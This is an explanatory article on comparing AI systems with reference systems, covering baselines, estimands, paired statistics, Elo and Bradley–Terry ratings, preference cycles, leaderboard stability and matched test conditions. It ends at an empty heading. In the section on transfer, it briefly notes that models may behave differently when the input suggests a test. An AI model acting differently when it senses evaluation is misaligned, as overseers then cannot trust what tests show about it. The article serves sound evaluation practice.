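# Head-to-head evaluation of AI systems against reference systems

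## What a head-to-head evaluation measures

A head-to-head evaluation is a trial in which an AI system and a known reference system do the same tasks, or play against each other, and an evaluator compares the results. The reference may be another AI system, a conventional program, a group of people, or people working without AI, who are compared with people working with it. For example, two chess programs might play a hundred games against each other, or two chatbots might answer the same thousand exam questions. AI developers run such trials to show that a new system improves on an old one, and government institutes run them to judge how far one country's models trail another's.

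Every head-to-head evaluation has six parts: the tested system, the reference system, the tasks, the conditions, the judge and the summary number. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) inventories the elements of many evaluation designs. Most of the six parts must be specified in detail. A system's name is not enough to identify it, because a new version or further training can change what it does. The conditions include whether the evaluator reaches the model through a programming interface or a chat window, how much randomness the model's settings allow, which tools it may use, and how many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) it may use. The judge can be an answer key, a person or another AI system. The summary number is often an average, such as the share of tasks solved, and Carro and colleagues warn that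 practitioners tend to confuse it with the quality it stands for.

In their framework, evaluators typically add a reference, or baseline, when they want a comparison. A head-to-head trial is always a comparison, so a reader needs the details above for both sides. A comparison is matched when the evaluator has kept everything except the systems as equal as possible.

Four more terms come up often. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A harness is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a system's best performance. Held-out tasks are tasks that their owner keeps private so that no developer can train or tune a model on them.

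### Why a score needs a reference

Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions on a new chemistry test. The questions may be so easy that every model of the past two years gets 90%, or so hard that working chemists get 40%. The score alone doesn't show which. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends baselines because without one an evaluator cannot say whether a score of 10% is strong or poor.

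A system can get the same score on two benchmarks but compare differently with a reference system on each. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. It scored 74% on both FrontierScience, a set of olympiad and doctoral-level science problems, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, scored 72% on the science problems and 79% on the software tasks. DeepSeek's model was therefore about level with Opus 4.6 in science and somewhat behind it in software.

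Comparing models head-to-head also cancels some errors. CAISI remarks that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, harness and token budget. If those differences lower both models' scores by about the same amount, the gap between them barely changes. The errors would not cancel if someone compared CAISI's figure for DeepSeek with another laboratory's figure for Opus.

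Even with a reference system, a test must be the right difficulty to separate stronger models from weaker ones. On one of CAISI's mathematics sets, all four models in its table scored between 92% and 99%. Evaluators call such a benchmark saturated because a better model has little room to score higher.

### Four kinds of reference

The choice of reference decides what an evaluator can learn, and the four usual choices lead to different questions.

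Comparing an AI system with a rival or earlier system helps show which of the two to use, or whether a new version is an improvement. The result is relative, goes out of date quickly, and depends heavily on who chose the reference system. For its cost comparison, CAISI excluded every American model that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. This result applies only to those two models, and a different filter could have selected a different reference.

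A conventional program is the natural reference for testing whether AI adds anything to existing software. *Comparing driving behavior of humans and autonomous driving* reports that the builders of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go, first compared it with existing game programs. Unlike other kinds of reference, an old program stays equally strong from year to year if it is run on the same machine with the same settings.

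To find out whether a system can do a job as well as the people who do it today, evaluators need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. People are difficult to use as a reference system. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that they get tired, whereas an algorithm can repeat a task many times without fatigue. People also can't set aside what they already know, so a driver looking out for pedestrians will draw on his knowledge of how pedestrians behave. The baseline also depends on which people are tested, so "better than humans" may mean better than specialists or better than people who signed up online.

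Finally, an evaluator can compare people who have AI with people who do not, usually through an uplift trial, which randomly assigns people or tasks to work with or without the system. The International Network describes this as a comparison against a "status quo", such as an internet search. Carro and colleagues leave such studies out of their framework because the studies measure the effect of a system in use. Their results can differ from those of a direct comparison between the system and people. A system might outperform doctors on written cases and still fail to improve the decisions of doctors who consult it, if they ignore its good advice or follow its bad advice.

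### Three claims that one result can carry

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses an imaginary clinical trial to explain what a comparison can support. Researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to standard care and follow them for three years. Survival is 65% in the treatment group and 40% in the standard-care group. The question is whether the new treatment is superior.

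More of the treated patients survived. This is indisputable, but it is a descriptive claim about only the patients in the study. A doctor deciding what to prescribe needs an inferential claim about patients in general. Statisticians call the quantity in the wider population the estimand, and the number the study produced the estimate. In this trial, the estimand for the new treatment is the probability that a patient from the relevant population would survive three years if treated, and 65% is an estimate of it. How good the estimate is depends partly on the size of the study. With 100 patients in each group, the usual 95% margin on the 25-point gap is about 13 points either way. With ten in each group, it is more than 40 points, so the trial would be compatible with no benefit.

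Calling the treatment superior is a further, evaluative claim. It requires that three-year survival be a good indicator of what "superior" should mean. Someone could accept every number in the study and still object that the side effects are terrible or that almost no one can afford the drug.

The same steps apply to AI systems. "System A solved 65% of a set of tasks and system B solved 40%" is a description. "A would solve more tasks of that kind than B" is an inference. "A is the better system" is an evaluation, which also depends on cost, speed, safety and whatever else the user cares about.

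*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which describes performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is inferred for all the questions that might have been in the set. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider margins of error because they also account for chance in which questions were chosen. When the researchers tested 22 language models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's announcement, *New Report*. For those pairs, the results show which model scored higher on the benchmark but don't establish that it would score higher on similar questions.

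Chouldechova and colleagues then change one detail of their clinical trial, so that it compares two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under standard care. This comparison would be worthless however many patients took part, because the two estimands are different quantities. Fewer people are alive after three years than after two, so a treatment that did nothing would appear to work. If patients die at a constant rate and 40% are alive after three years, about 54% were alive after two. The useless treatment would show a survival rate about 14 percentage points higher than standard care, and the difference would be statistically significant in a large enough study.

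Success rates in AI evaluation often depend on how many attempts a system gets. If a system solves a task on one attempt in five, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Comparing that 89% with a reference system's single-attempt rate is like comparing one medical treatment's results after two years with another's after three. No competent medical researcher would do that, but the equivalent mistake is easier to make in AI evaluation, where the difference is often in the number of attempts rather than years.

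Head-to-head evaluations can also differ in the unit they average over. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes three ways to compare the same two models: on a benchmark, in conversations with simulated users, and in an A/B test, which randomly assigns real users to one model or the other. Each method averages the scores for each model and subtracts one average from the other. But the average is over prompts in a benchmark, whole conversations with simulated users, or real users in an A/B test, so a five-point lead means something different in each.

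Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, therefore propose that evaluators define the estimand explicitly, a practice taken from international guidelines for clinical trials. In their examples, which include language model benchmarking, common methods rank competing models in the wrong order with high probability, even when the true difference between them is large.

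### Performance and capability

A trial records performance, which is what a system did on certain tasks under certain conditions. Readers usually want to know about capability, which is what the system can do when given a full chance. *Just aware enough* (2026) uses Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tries". Requiring reliability excludes lucky successes, and specifying appropriate conditions allows for failures caused by an unsuitable set-up. Harding and Sharadin also require that success not be a coincidence, so a model that has memorised the answers does not qualify.

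Test performance can overstate or understate a system's competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. It argues that researchers who study language models worry almost exclusively about the first kind of error. The second is also fairly common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that cannot reply in the format a test requires, although the probabilities they assign to the possible answers show the relevant competence. It also notes that human participants may receive instructions and practice rounds while the model gets neither. In a head-to-head evaluation, testing the reference system this carelessly understates its competence and makes the system under test look better by comparison.

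*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that evaluators cannot observe a capability directly and must infer it from performance on a variety of tasks. An average score alone is weak evidence for that inference. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a hypothetical example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four, so it averages 60%. Another solves nine tasks on some attempts but no task on all four attempts. If 24 of its 40 attempts succeed, it also averages 60%. The second model can solve three more tasks than the first, but none of them reliably.

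NIST reports that a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups of questions, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic group, the models' results in the table group varied more between questions and less between repeated attempts at the same question.

### Random error, bias and transfer

Random error comes from chance in which tasks were included in the test and in how the model happened to answer them. It shrinks as the trial grows. On a test of 100 independent questions, a system with a true success rate of 73% will usually score between 64% and 82%, so DeepSeek's two-point lead in science would be little evidence of a real difference on a test of that size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% of the language-model benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed in 2025 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests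 to compare results.

Bias pushes results in one direction and stays however large the trial becomes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs of each. That sounds fair. But a judge can err by rejecting successes or by accepting failures, and the mixture may differ between systems. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

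(share of successes accepted × α) + (share of failures accepted × (1 − α)).

In one example, a judge scores two systems at 46% and 60%. These scores would result if both systems succeeded on half the tasks, but the judge accepted 76% of the first system's successes and 16% of its failures, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Testing ten thousand more tasks would then make the evaluator more confident in the 14-point gap, even though the systems perform equally well.

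Bias can also enter earlier, in the step from an idea to a test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) follows Wallach and colleagues in separating a loose background concept, a precise version of it, the instrument that measures the precise version, and the resulting measurements. For example, "good at programming" might become "can repair reported faults in existing software", then a set of 500 repairs, then a score. A test has construct validity if its scores measure the concept they are supposed to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless because they lack evidence of construct validity. That seems too harsh for comparisons with a modest conclusion. A set of 500 repairs may be a good way to find out which of two systems repairs more faults, even though it is a poor measure of programming in general. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly notes that a benchmark can register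 a meaningful change even if it is unsuitable as a broad label of capability.

If the conditions were equal, the judge was unbiased and the test measured what its designers intended, the result is valid inside the trial. Whether it transfers to other tasks, other benchmarks or real use is a separate question, and usually the one that money or safety depends on. A model that answers customers' questions well when each arrives as a neat paragraph may do worse with real customers, who leave things out and change their minds. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to make prompts, style of interaction and difficulty as close to actual use as is practical. It also warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, a cue that real use is unlikely to contain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations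 to demonstrate internal and external validity as separate obligations, as well as reproducibility.

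## How wins and losses become a measure of strength

Suppose that systems A and B attempt the same 500 tasks. Both solve 300 of them, only A solves 60, only B solves 40, and neither solves 100. A therefore solves 360 tasks (72%) and B solves 340 (68%). How strongly this four-point lead suggests that A is better depends on how often the two systems succeeded or failed on the same tasks, which the percentages don't show.

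### Pairing the tasks

An analyst who has only the percentages must treat them as results from two separate tests, so the random errors of both scores add to the uncertainty in A's lead. The lead's 95% margin is about 5.7 points, so it could easily be luck. With task-by-task results, the analyst can subtract B's result from A's on every task. The difference is 0 on 400 tasks, +1 on 60 and −1 on 40. The average is still four points, but its margin is only about 3.9 points, because a hard task lowers both systems' scores and this shared effect cancels in the subtraction. Without pairing, each system would have to attempt about 1,060 tasks to give the same precision.

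Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this practice wherever two models answer the same questions. The gain follows from a standard identity:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive when the two systems tend to do well on the same questions, which is likely even for unrelated models. Miller encourages developers to publish the paired differences and the correlation between the models' scores, since outsiders cannot calculate these from the models' average scores.

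Even with pairing, A's lead is borderline. Only the 100 tasks that one system solved and the other failed help show which is better, and A won those 60 to 40. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives a split at least that uneven about 5.7% of the time, so by this exact test the lead just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It just passes if judged by the approximate 3.9-point margin of error. With a result this close, it makes sense to run more tasks.

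Miller gives a formula for how many. In its simplest form, with one answer per task, it is

n = 7.85 × (variance of the per-task difference) ÷ (gap)²

The constant corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. In the example the variance is about 0.2, so detecting a true four-point lead takes about 970 tasks. With 500 tasks the chance is only about 50%. Miller's own illustration gives 969 questions for a three-point gap, but the calculation uses a variance of 1/9, while the stated assumptions give 1/12. The corrected figure is about 730, which is still too low for tasks that a system either passes or fails. With the variance of the 500-task example, detecting a three-point gap takes over 1,700 tasks, so Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is a minimum.

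These calculations assume independent questions, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar ones. For *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules written by engineers. They estimate that the set carries about as much information as 130 independent questions. For a model that scores 74%, this widens the 95% margin of error from about 1 point to about 7.6. The top three models finished within a point of each other, so the benchmark cannot separate them. Miller found a similar problem in a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

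Repeating each question helps less than adding new questions, because repeats only average out chance in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, getting a second answer to every question cuts the variance of a model's score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Comparing many systems also raises the risk of false positives. Nine models make 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good, a 5% threshold would produce one or two "significant" differences on average. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only the averages were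 public, so Chandrahas could not pair the results. Pairing might well have made some of those three gaps significant.

### From results to ratings

Twenty systems make 190 pairs, some of which may never have met. Evaluators therefore often summarise the results with one number per system. The best-known method is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score against B is

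E_A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%. A 100-point lead gives about 64%, and a 400-point lead about 91%.

After each game, the system moves both ratings towards the result:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is A's actual score and K sets the size of the step. If K is 32 and both systems start at 1,000, a win for A raises its rating to 1,016 and lowers B's to 984. An expected win moves the ratings less than a surprising one.

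Under this rule, the final ratings depend on the order of the games, a weakness that Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*. Suppose that A beats B ten times and then loses ten times. Their records are identical, but with K at 32 A finishes about 130 points behind, because the later games outweigh the earlier ones. Giving recent games more weight makes some sense for a chess player, whose form changes, but not for a language model that its developer has frozen.

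The Bradley–Terry model removes the problem by fitting all the results at once. It gives every system i a strength θ_i and sets

P(i beats j) = e^θ_i ÷ (e^θ_i + e^θ_j)

The analyst then looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If W_ij is the number of times that i beat j, the likelihood is the product of P(i beats j)^W_ij over all ordered pairs, and its logarithm is

ln L = Σ W_ij × ln P(i beats j)

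This expression depends only on the totals W_ij, so the order of the games doesn't affect the ratings. Multiplying the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, puts them on the Elo scale. Many published "Elo ratings" of language models come from this procedure. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), they include those of LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers to the same prompt.

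The fit also uses indirect evidence. If A beats C 64% of the time and C beats B 64% of the time, A is rated 100 points above C and 200 above B, so the model predicts that A would beat B in 76% of games even if they have never played. Item response theory extends this idea by treating each task as an opponent with its own strength. Later comparisons between countries' models rely on this theory.

The analyst must also decide how to count draws. Suppose A wins 50 games against B, loses 30 and draws 20. If each draw counts as half a win for each system, A's score is 60% and its lead is 70 points. If the analyst discards the draws, A has won 62.5% of the remaining games and leads by 89 points. Chatbot Arena has used the half-win convention. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, prefer the Davidson model, which adds a parameter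 for how common draws are. With only two systems, this model also gives A a lead of 89 points. A reader who compares gaps from two leaderboards needs to know which convention each one uses.

The choice of formula seems to matter less for the order of the systems. *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark in which eight AI models build interactive data displays, ranked the AI models with Bradley–Terry, with a similar statistical model that uses the normal distribution, and by average win rate. All three methods gave the same order.

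### How many games a gap requires

A small rating gap means a nearly even contest. A system that is 20 rating points stronger than its opponent wins 52.9% of games. Distinguishing that from 50% requires a 95% margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, which takes about 1,150 games without draws. Halving the rating gap roughly quadruples the number of games needed.

| Rating gap | Expected wins of the stronger system | Games until the 95% margin equals the lead |
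|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | about 1,150 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | about 180 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | about 45 |

These figures are low, because a trial of that size would find a significant difference only about half the time. For an 80% chance of finding a 20-point gap, you need about 2,400 games. Many voters also don't pick a winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of arena voting, reports that 18.7% of votes were ties and another 17.0% were for "both are bad". If only decisive votes count, collecting 1,150 of them takes about 1,800 votes in total.

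Comparing two systems directly takes far fewer games than comparing each with a third. If two systems 20 points apart each play a reference about as strong as they are, each needs some 2,300 games before their win rates separate, which is four times as many games in total as a direct match needs. A poorly matched reference requires even more. Against an opponent 400 points weaker, the two systems would win about 90.9% and 91.8% of their games, and separating those figures takes over 7,000 games each. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, make the general point that a baseline which is far too strong or too weak gives nearly one-sided results that hardly distinguish the candidates. Pairing the results by prompt would recover part of the loss, but it cannot add much information when one side almost always wins.

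### What a rating leaves out

Ratings have no natural zero. Adding 500 points to every system's rating changes no prediction, so each leaderboard has to fix one model's rating as a reference point. Chatbot Arena set an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. Henniger and Poesia (2026), in *The Token Games*, gave 1,000 points to the first model in alphabetical order, Claude Haiku 4.5. A rating of 1,300 on one of these scales can't be compared with 1,300 on the other. Neither figure shows whether a system is good enough for a particular job, because a model can rank first even when every model in the pool fails at the task.

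Ratings also depend on the tasks. In the Token Games, two models take turns setting each other programming puzzles. A model scores when its opponent fails a puzzle that it set and can solve, and it concedes the point if its own solution is wrong. GPT-5.4 came first with 1,746 points and GPT-5.5 second with 1,445, a gap that implies the older model would win about 85% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions, GPT-5.5 led by 43.6% to 40.3%. Both results can be correct, since setting a puzzle that defeats a strong opponent takes a different skill from answering exam questions.

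A system's rating also depends on which opponents are in the pool. If the Bradley–Terry model described the contests perfectly, adding or removing an opponent would change the other ratings only through random error, but real contests never fit the model perfectly. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that removing influential competitors from sets of pairwise results changed the order of many of those that remained. The same can happen when a leaderboard retires an old model. A developer can also gain an advantage by entering many variants of one model and publishing the best.

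Finally, giving each system one number assumes that strength has only one dimension. In Henniger and Poesia's results, GPT-5.5 with little reasoning effort solved 89% of the valid puzzles its opponents set for it, the fifth-best rate among 18 models. But it ranked twelfth at setting puzzles and fourteenth overall, so someone choosing a puzzle-solver by overall rating would have overlooked one of the best.

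### Cycles and the choice of a single reference

The assumption fails when results form a cycle. Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Every system wins half of its games. The best Bradley–Terry fit makes each system's expected number of wins equal its actual number, so all three get the same rating. The ratings then predict a 50% win rate for every pairing, which is wrong by 20 percentage points each time.

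Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 70% of their games. An evaluator who compares every system with one reference would never notice this cycle, and the choice of reference would determine which system ranks first. With C as the reference, B wins 70% and A wins 30%, so B ranks above A even though A usually beats B. With A as the reference, C ranks above B, and with B as the reference, A ranks above C.

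Milder cycles are harder to spot because the fitted ratings can still give a sensible-looking order. If C and A are evenly matched in the example and the other two results stay the same, the fitted ratings put A about 47 points above B, and B the same distance above C. The model then predicts that A beats B in 57% of games and beats C in 63%, but the true rates are 70% and 50%.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses the Hodge decomposition to split pairwise results into a part that differences in rating can explain and a part made up of cycles, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Bradley–Terry assumes that the cyclic part is zero, so it fails in the first example, where that part accounts for all of the results.

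The size of the circular part depends on the contest. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) recounts earlier work on this in game-playing programs. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) used geometry to separate the two parts for agents in competitive games. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) argued that real games resemble spinning tops, with most cycles among strategies of middling skill and fewer among very weak or very strong ones. A rating should therefore be more reliable for separating beginners from experts than for ranking players of middling skill. This is also why developers tested programs for complex games such as StarCraft against varied opponents.

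Xu and colleagues looked for cycles among 20 language models released by September 2024, using GPT-4-Turbo to judge pairs of answers to a varied set of instructions. The judge's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions for three models of clearly different strength and on 8.5% for three similar models. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the rate was between 21% and 23%, whatever the models.

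GPT-3.5-Turbo's inconsistency as a judge is close to what pure guessing would produce. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) defines a cycle rate as the number of three-way cycles divided by the number of possible triples. If a judge decided each of the three verdicts in a triple by coin toss, two of the eight possible outcomes would be cycles, so the expected rate would be 25%. The inconsistency is therefore evidence about the judge, and it doesn't establish that the models' strengths and weaknesses form cycles.

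The averages support this reading. Once Xu and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged over all the instructions, they found no full cycles among the 20 models. Smaller inconsistencies remained. For example, GPT-4-Turbo was level with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72% of the time.

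Deviations of that size were enough to disturb rankings that used a single reference. The researchers made 20 rankings, each with a different model as the reference. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all of them, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of places on average. When every model instead played every other and a Bradley–Terry fit combined the results, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. The improvement is small, and many of the changes of place were probably swaps between near-equals, which matter mainly to developers competing for a particular rank. But a tournament need not require many more comparisons than a single reference. Xu and colleagues' shortened version matches each new model with opponents near its own level, so adding one to a table of 20 takes about 5 comparisons with other models instead of 20.

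Cycles can also arise without an inconsistent judge when several measures decide the contest. Suppose three systems rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on speed and C, A, B on brevity. Then A beats B on two of the three measures, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) searched for this pattern in published MMLU results, treating measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. The test was lenient, because one cycle among any three models on any three of six measures was enough. Still, the finding shows that "better on most measures" may not produce an order. The evaluator then has to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed, which is a value judgment that cannot be derived from a rating formula.

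Huang, Sun and Yang propose reducing cycles before fitting the ratings. They use a language model to reword each prompt several times, then collect verdicts on all the versions and discard the versions whose verdicts contain too many cycles. This should work well when the cycles come from the judge's mistakes. If they come from real differences between the systems, the method discards evidence that one number per system is inadequate, and the resulting ranking looks more reliable than it should.

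### How firm is a place in the ranking?

Analysts often use the bootstrap to estimate a rating's margin of error. They draw a new set of games at random from the observed ones, with repeats allowed, refit the ratings, and repeat the process many times. The spread of the refitted ratings indicates the random error. In the Token Games, each of the 18 models played 102 duels, and most ratings had margins of roughly 80 to 100 points either way. The top two models kept their places in 97% of the resamples, but the same three models filled the top three places in only 61%.

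When several models answer the same tasks, it is better to resample whole tasks, because one strange task affects many comparisons. *DashArena* did this with its 120 tasks and also checked how the ranking settled as the number of tasks grew. In samples of 25 tasks, about 10% of model pairs were ordered differently than in the full ranking, and in samples of 100 tasks, about 3% were. The 3% figure makes the ranking look somewhat more stable than it is, because any 100 of the 120 tasks are bound to resemble the full set.

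A harsher test is to find and remove the votes that most affect the ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this with 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* and found that removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, one of the top two had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. Such upsets have an unusually large influence for the same reason that they move Elo ratings most. If a model's predicted chance of winning is 91%, a loss differs from the prediction by 0.91, whereas a loss between equals differs by only 0.5.

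Oyarhoseini and colleagues studied the same data with a similar method and needed five deletions, or three reversed votes, to change the leader. The two counts don't conflict, because each search found a number of changes that is enough without proving that fewer would fail.

These results don't make arena rankings worthless, because both groups searched for the most damaging votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues altered 30 votes at random, the overall order barely moved. Professional basketball looks almost as fragile by this standard, since Huang, Shen and colleagues could change the top team by dropping 17 of 109,892 games. The two votes show that the two versions of GPT-4 were effectively tied. The data set covers 64 models, so each took part in about 1,800 votes on average, which is barely enough to detect a 20-point gap. Ranking two models first and second is a mistake when the votes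 can't separate them.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter criterion, which counted two models as having swapped places only if their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Meeting this criterion took about 13 times as many altered votes on average, although in several data sets it still took fewer than 5% of the votes. The quality of the comparisons also matters. In MT-Bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, Huang, Shen and colleagues had to drop 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the leader.

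Another limit of bootstrap margins is that they measure only random error, which matters when an AI judge replaces human voters. Kargi and Salinas had eight AI judges each compare about 25,000 pairs of answers from 55 models, and checked the resulting ratings against those from human votes. The judges mostly got the order right, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. But their ratings were off by 27.5 to 63.4 points on average, too high for strong models and too low for weak ones. Resampling the same judge's verdicts reproduces this pattern every time, so the bootstrap cannot reveal it.

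Kargi and Salinas attribute much of the error to recording every verdict as only a win or a loss, which counts an 8-to-2 victory the same as a 9-to-8 one. They instead convert the judge's score difference s into a probability of winning, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βs)), and use that probability in the Bradley–Terry fit. The constant β controls how quickly the probability approaches 1 as s increases. This reduced the average error to 17.9 points.

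They then put an interval around each rating using split conformal prediction. For every model that already has a human rating, they divide the judge's error by the bootstrap standard error. With 54 such models and a target of 90%, they take the 50th smallest ratio and multiply it by the new model's standard error to get the margin. If that ratio were 4 and the standard error 10 points, the interval would extend 40 points either way. Because the margin is based on past errors, it allows for the judge's systematic mistakes as well as its random ones. With plain wins and losses, the typical interval was 132 to 261 points wide, depending on the judge, which is too wide to separate most neighbours on a leaderboard. Fractional scores made the intervals much narrower.

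The 90% guarantee holds on average for new models that resemble those in the calibration set. It also applies to the rating that human voters would give, which is only an estimate of which answers people prefer. The guarantee is weakest for models stronger than any in that set, which are the ones developers are most likely to want forecasts for.

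## Giving both systems equal conditions and a full chance to perform

Playing more games can't correct a lead that comes from unequal conditions, such as giving one chess program ten minutes per move and its opponent only one.

### What an evaluator has to match

Evaluators should first check that the results they compare come from the same versions of the model and the test. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics questions on which most rival models scored about 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute that created and runs the test, reported in April 2025 that o3 scored about 10%. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI's figure came from a prerelease version of o3, and the set of problems had also changed in the meantime.

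Because two things changed at once, nobody can tell from the scores how much of the 15-point drop each one caused. The lower score means that the announced lead over rival models was a poor guide for customers, who could only use the released version, but it doesn't prove that the higher score was false. Comparing the new 10% with the rivals' old 2% wouldn't be fair either, because the rivals were tested on the older problems.

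Smaller differences in the task set matter too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. A model that solves 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solves. Epoch's own runs use 484 tasks.

Equal conditions also include time and computing power, which means the clock and processors for a game program, and mainly the token budget and reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering) for a language model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a case where the effort setting was wrong for the purpose. After launching GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI changed the score it listed for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the ExploitBench test from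 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from an effort level that OpenAI doesn't sell.

An evaluator also has to match the systems' tools and information. A model with a web browser can look up facts that another must recall, and may find the test's answers online. Information includes the wording of the prompt and anything the system can consult during the trial, such as a chess program's book of opening moves. The harness combines many of these choices.

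### Identical conditions, or the best conditions for each

Evaluators match conditions in two ways. One is to give both systems the same time limit, budget and harness. The other is to give each system the conditions that suit it best, usually within a common limit such as price.

Giving both systems identical conditions tests which one does more with the same resources. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, does this for its public dashboard. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes running every model in the same command-line harness, Terminus-2, instead of the harnesses that developers build for their own models. Giving each system the conditions that suit it best tests how much it can do when set up competently. This matters to a company choosing between two products and to a government worried about what a model could do in skilled hands.

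Epoch AI similarly recommends using a standard harness to compare models and a leading product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to find out what the best systems can do. It also warns that customising a harness for each model invites evaluators to keep adjusting it until the score on that test goes up. Another weakness of the best-conditions rule is that nobody can say when a system has been tuned enough, so a developer might spend months on its own system and an afternoon on the rival's, then describe both as fully set up.

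Identical conditions can still favour one system, because somebody has to choose them. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra improve a small program that trains a language model. They set nine targets, such as the fewest parameters or the shortest training time, and ran both models in six harnesses that organise the search differently. They wanted to compare the harnesses, but their results can also be used to compare the models. In AutoScientists, a harness that coordinates a team of agents, Opus 5 got the better result on all nine targets. In GEAR, which evolves a population of candidate programs, Astra won five targets and Opus 5 won four.

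An evaluator who used AutoScientists as the shared harness would have reported a decisive win for one model, while one who used GEAR would have reported a near tie. Chance may explain part of the difference, since each figure is the best result of a search that could have turned out differently. It is safer to run both models in several shared harnesses and check whether the same one keeps winning.

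### AlphaZero against Stockfish

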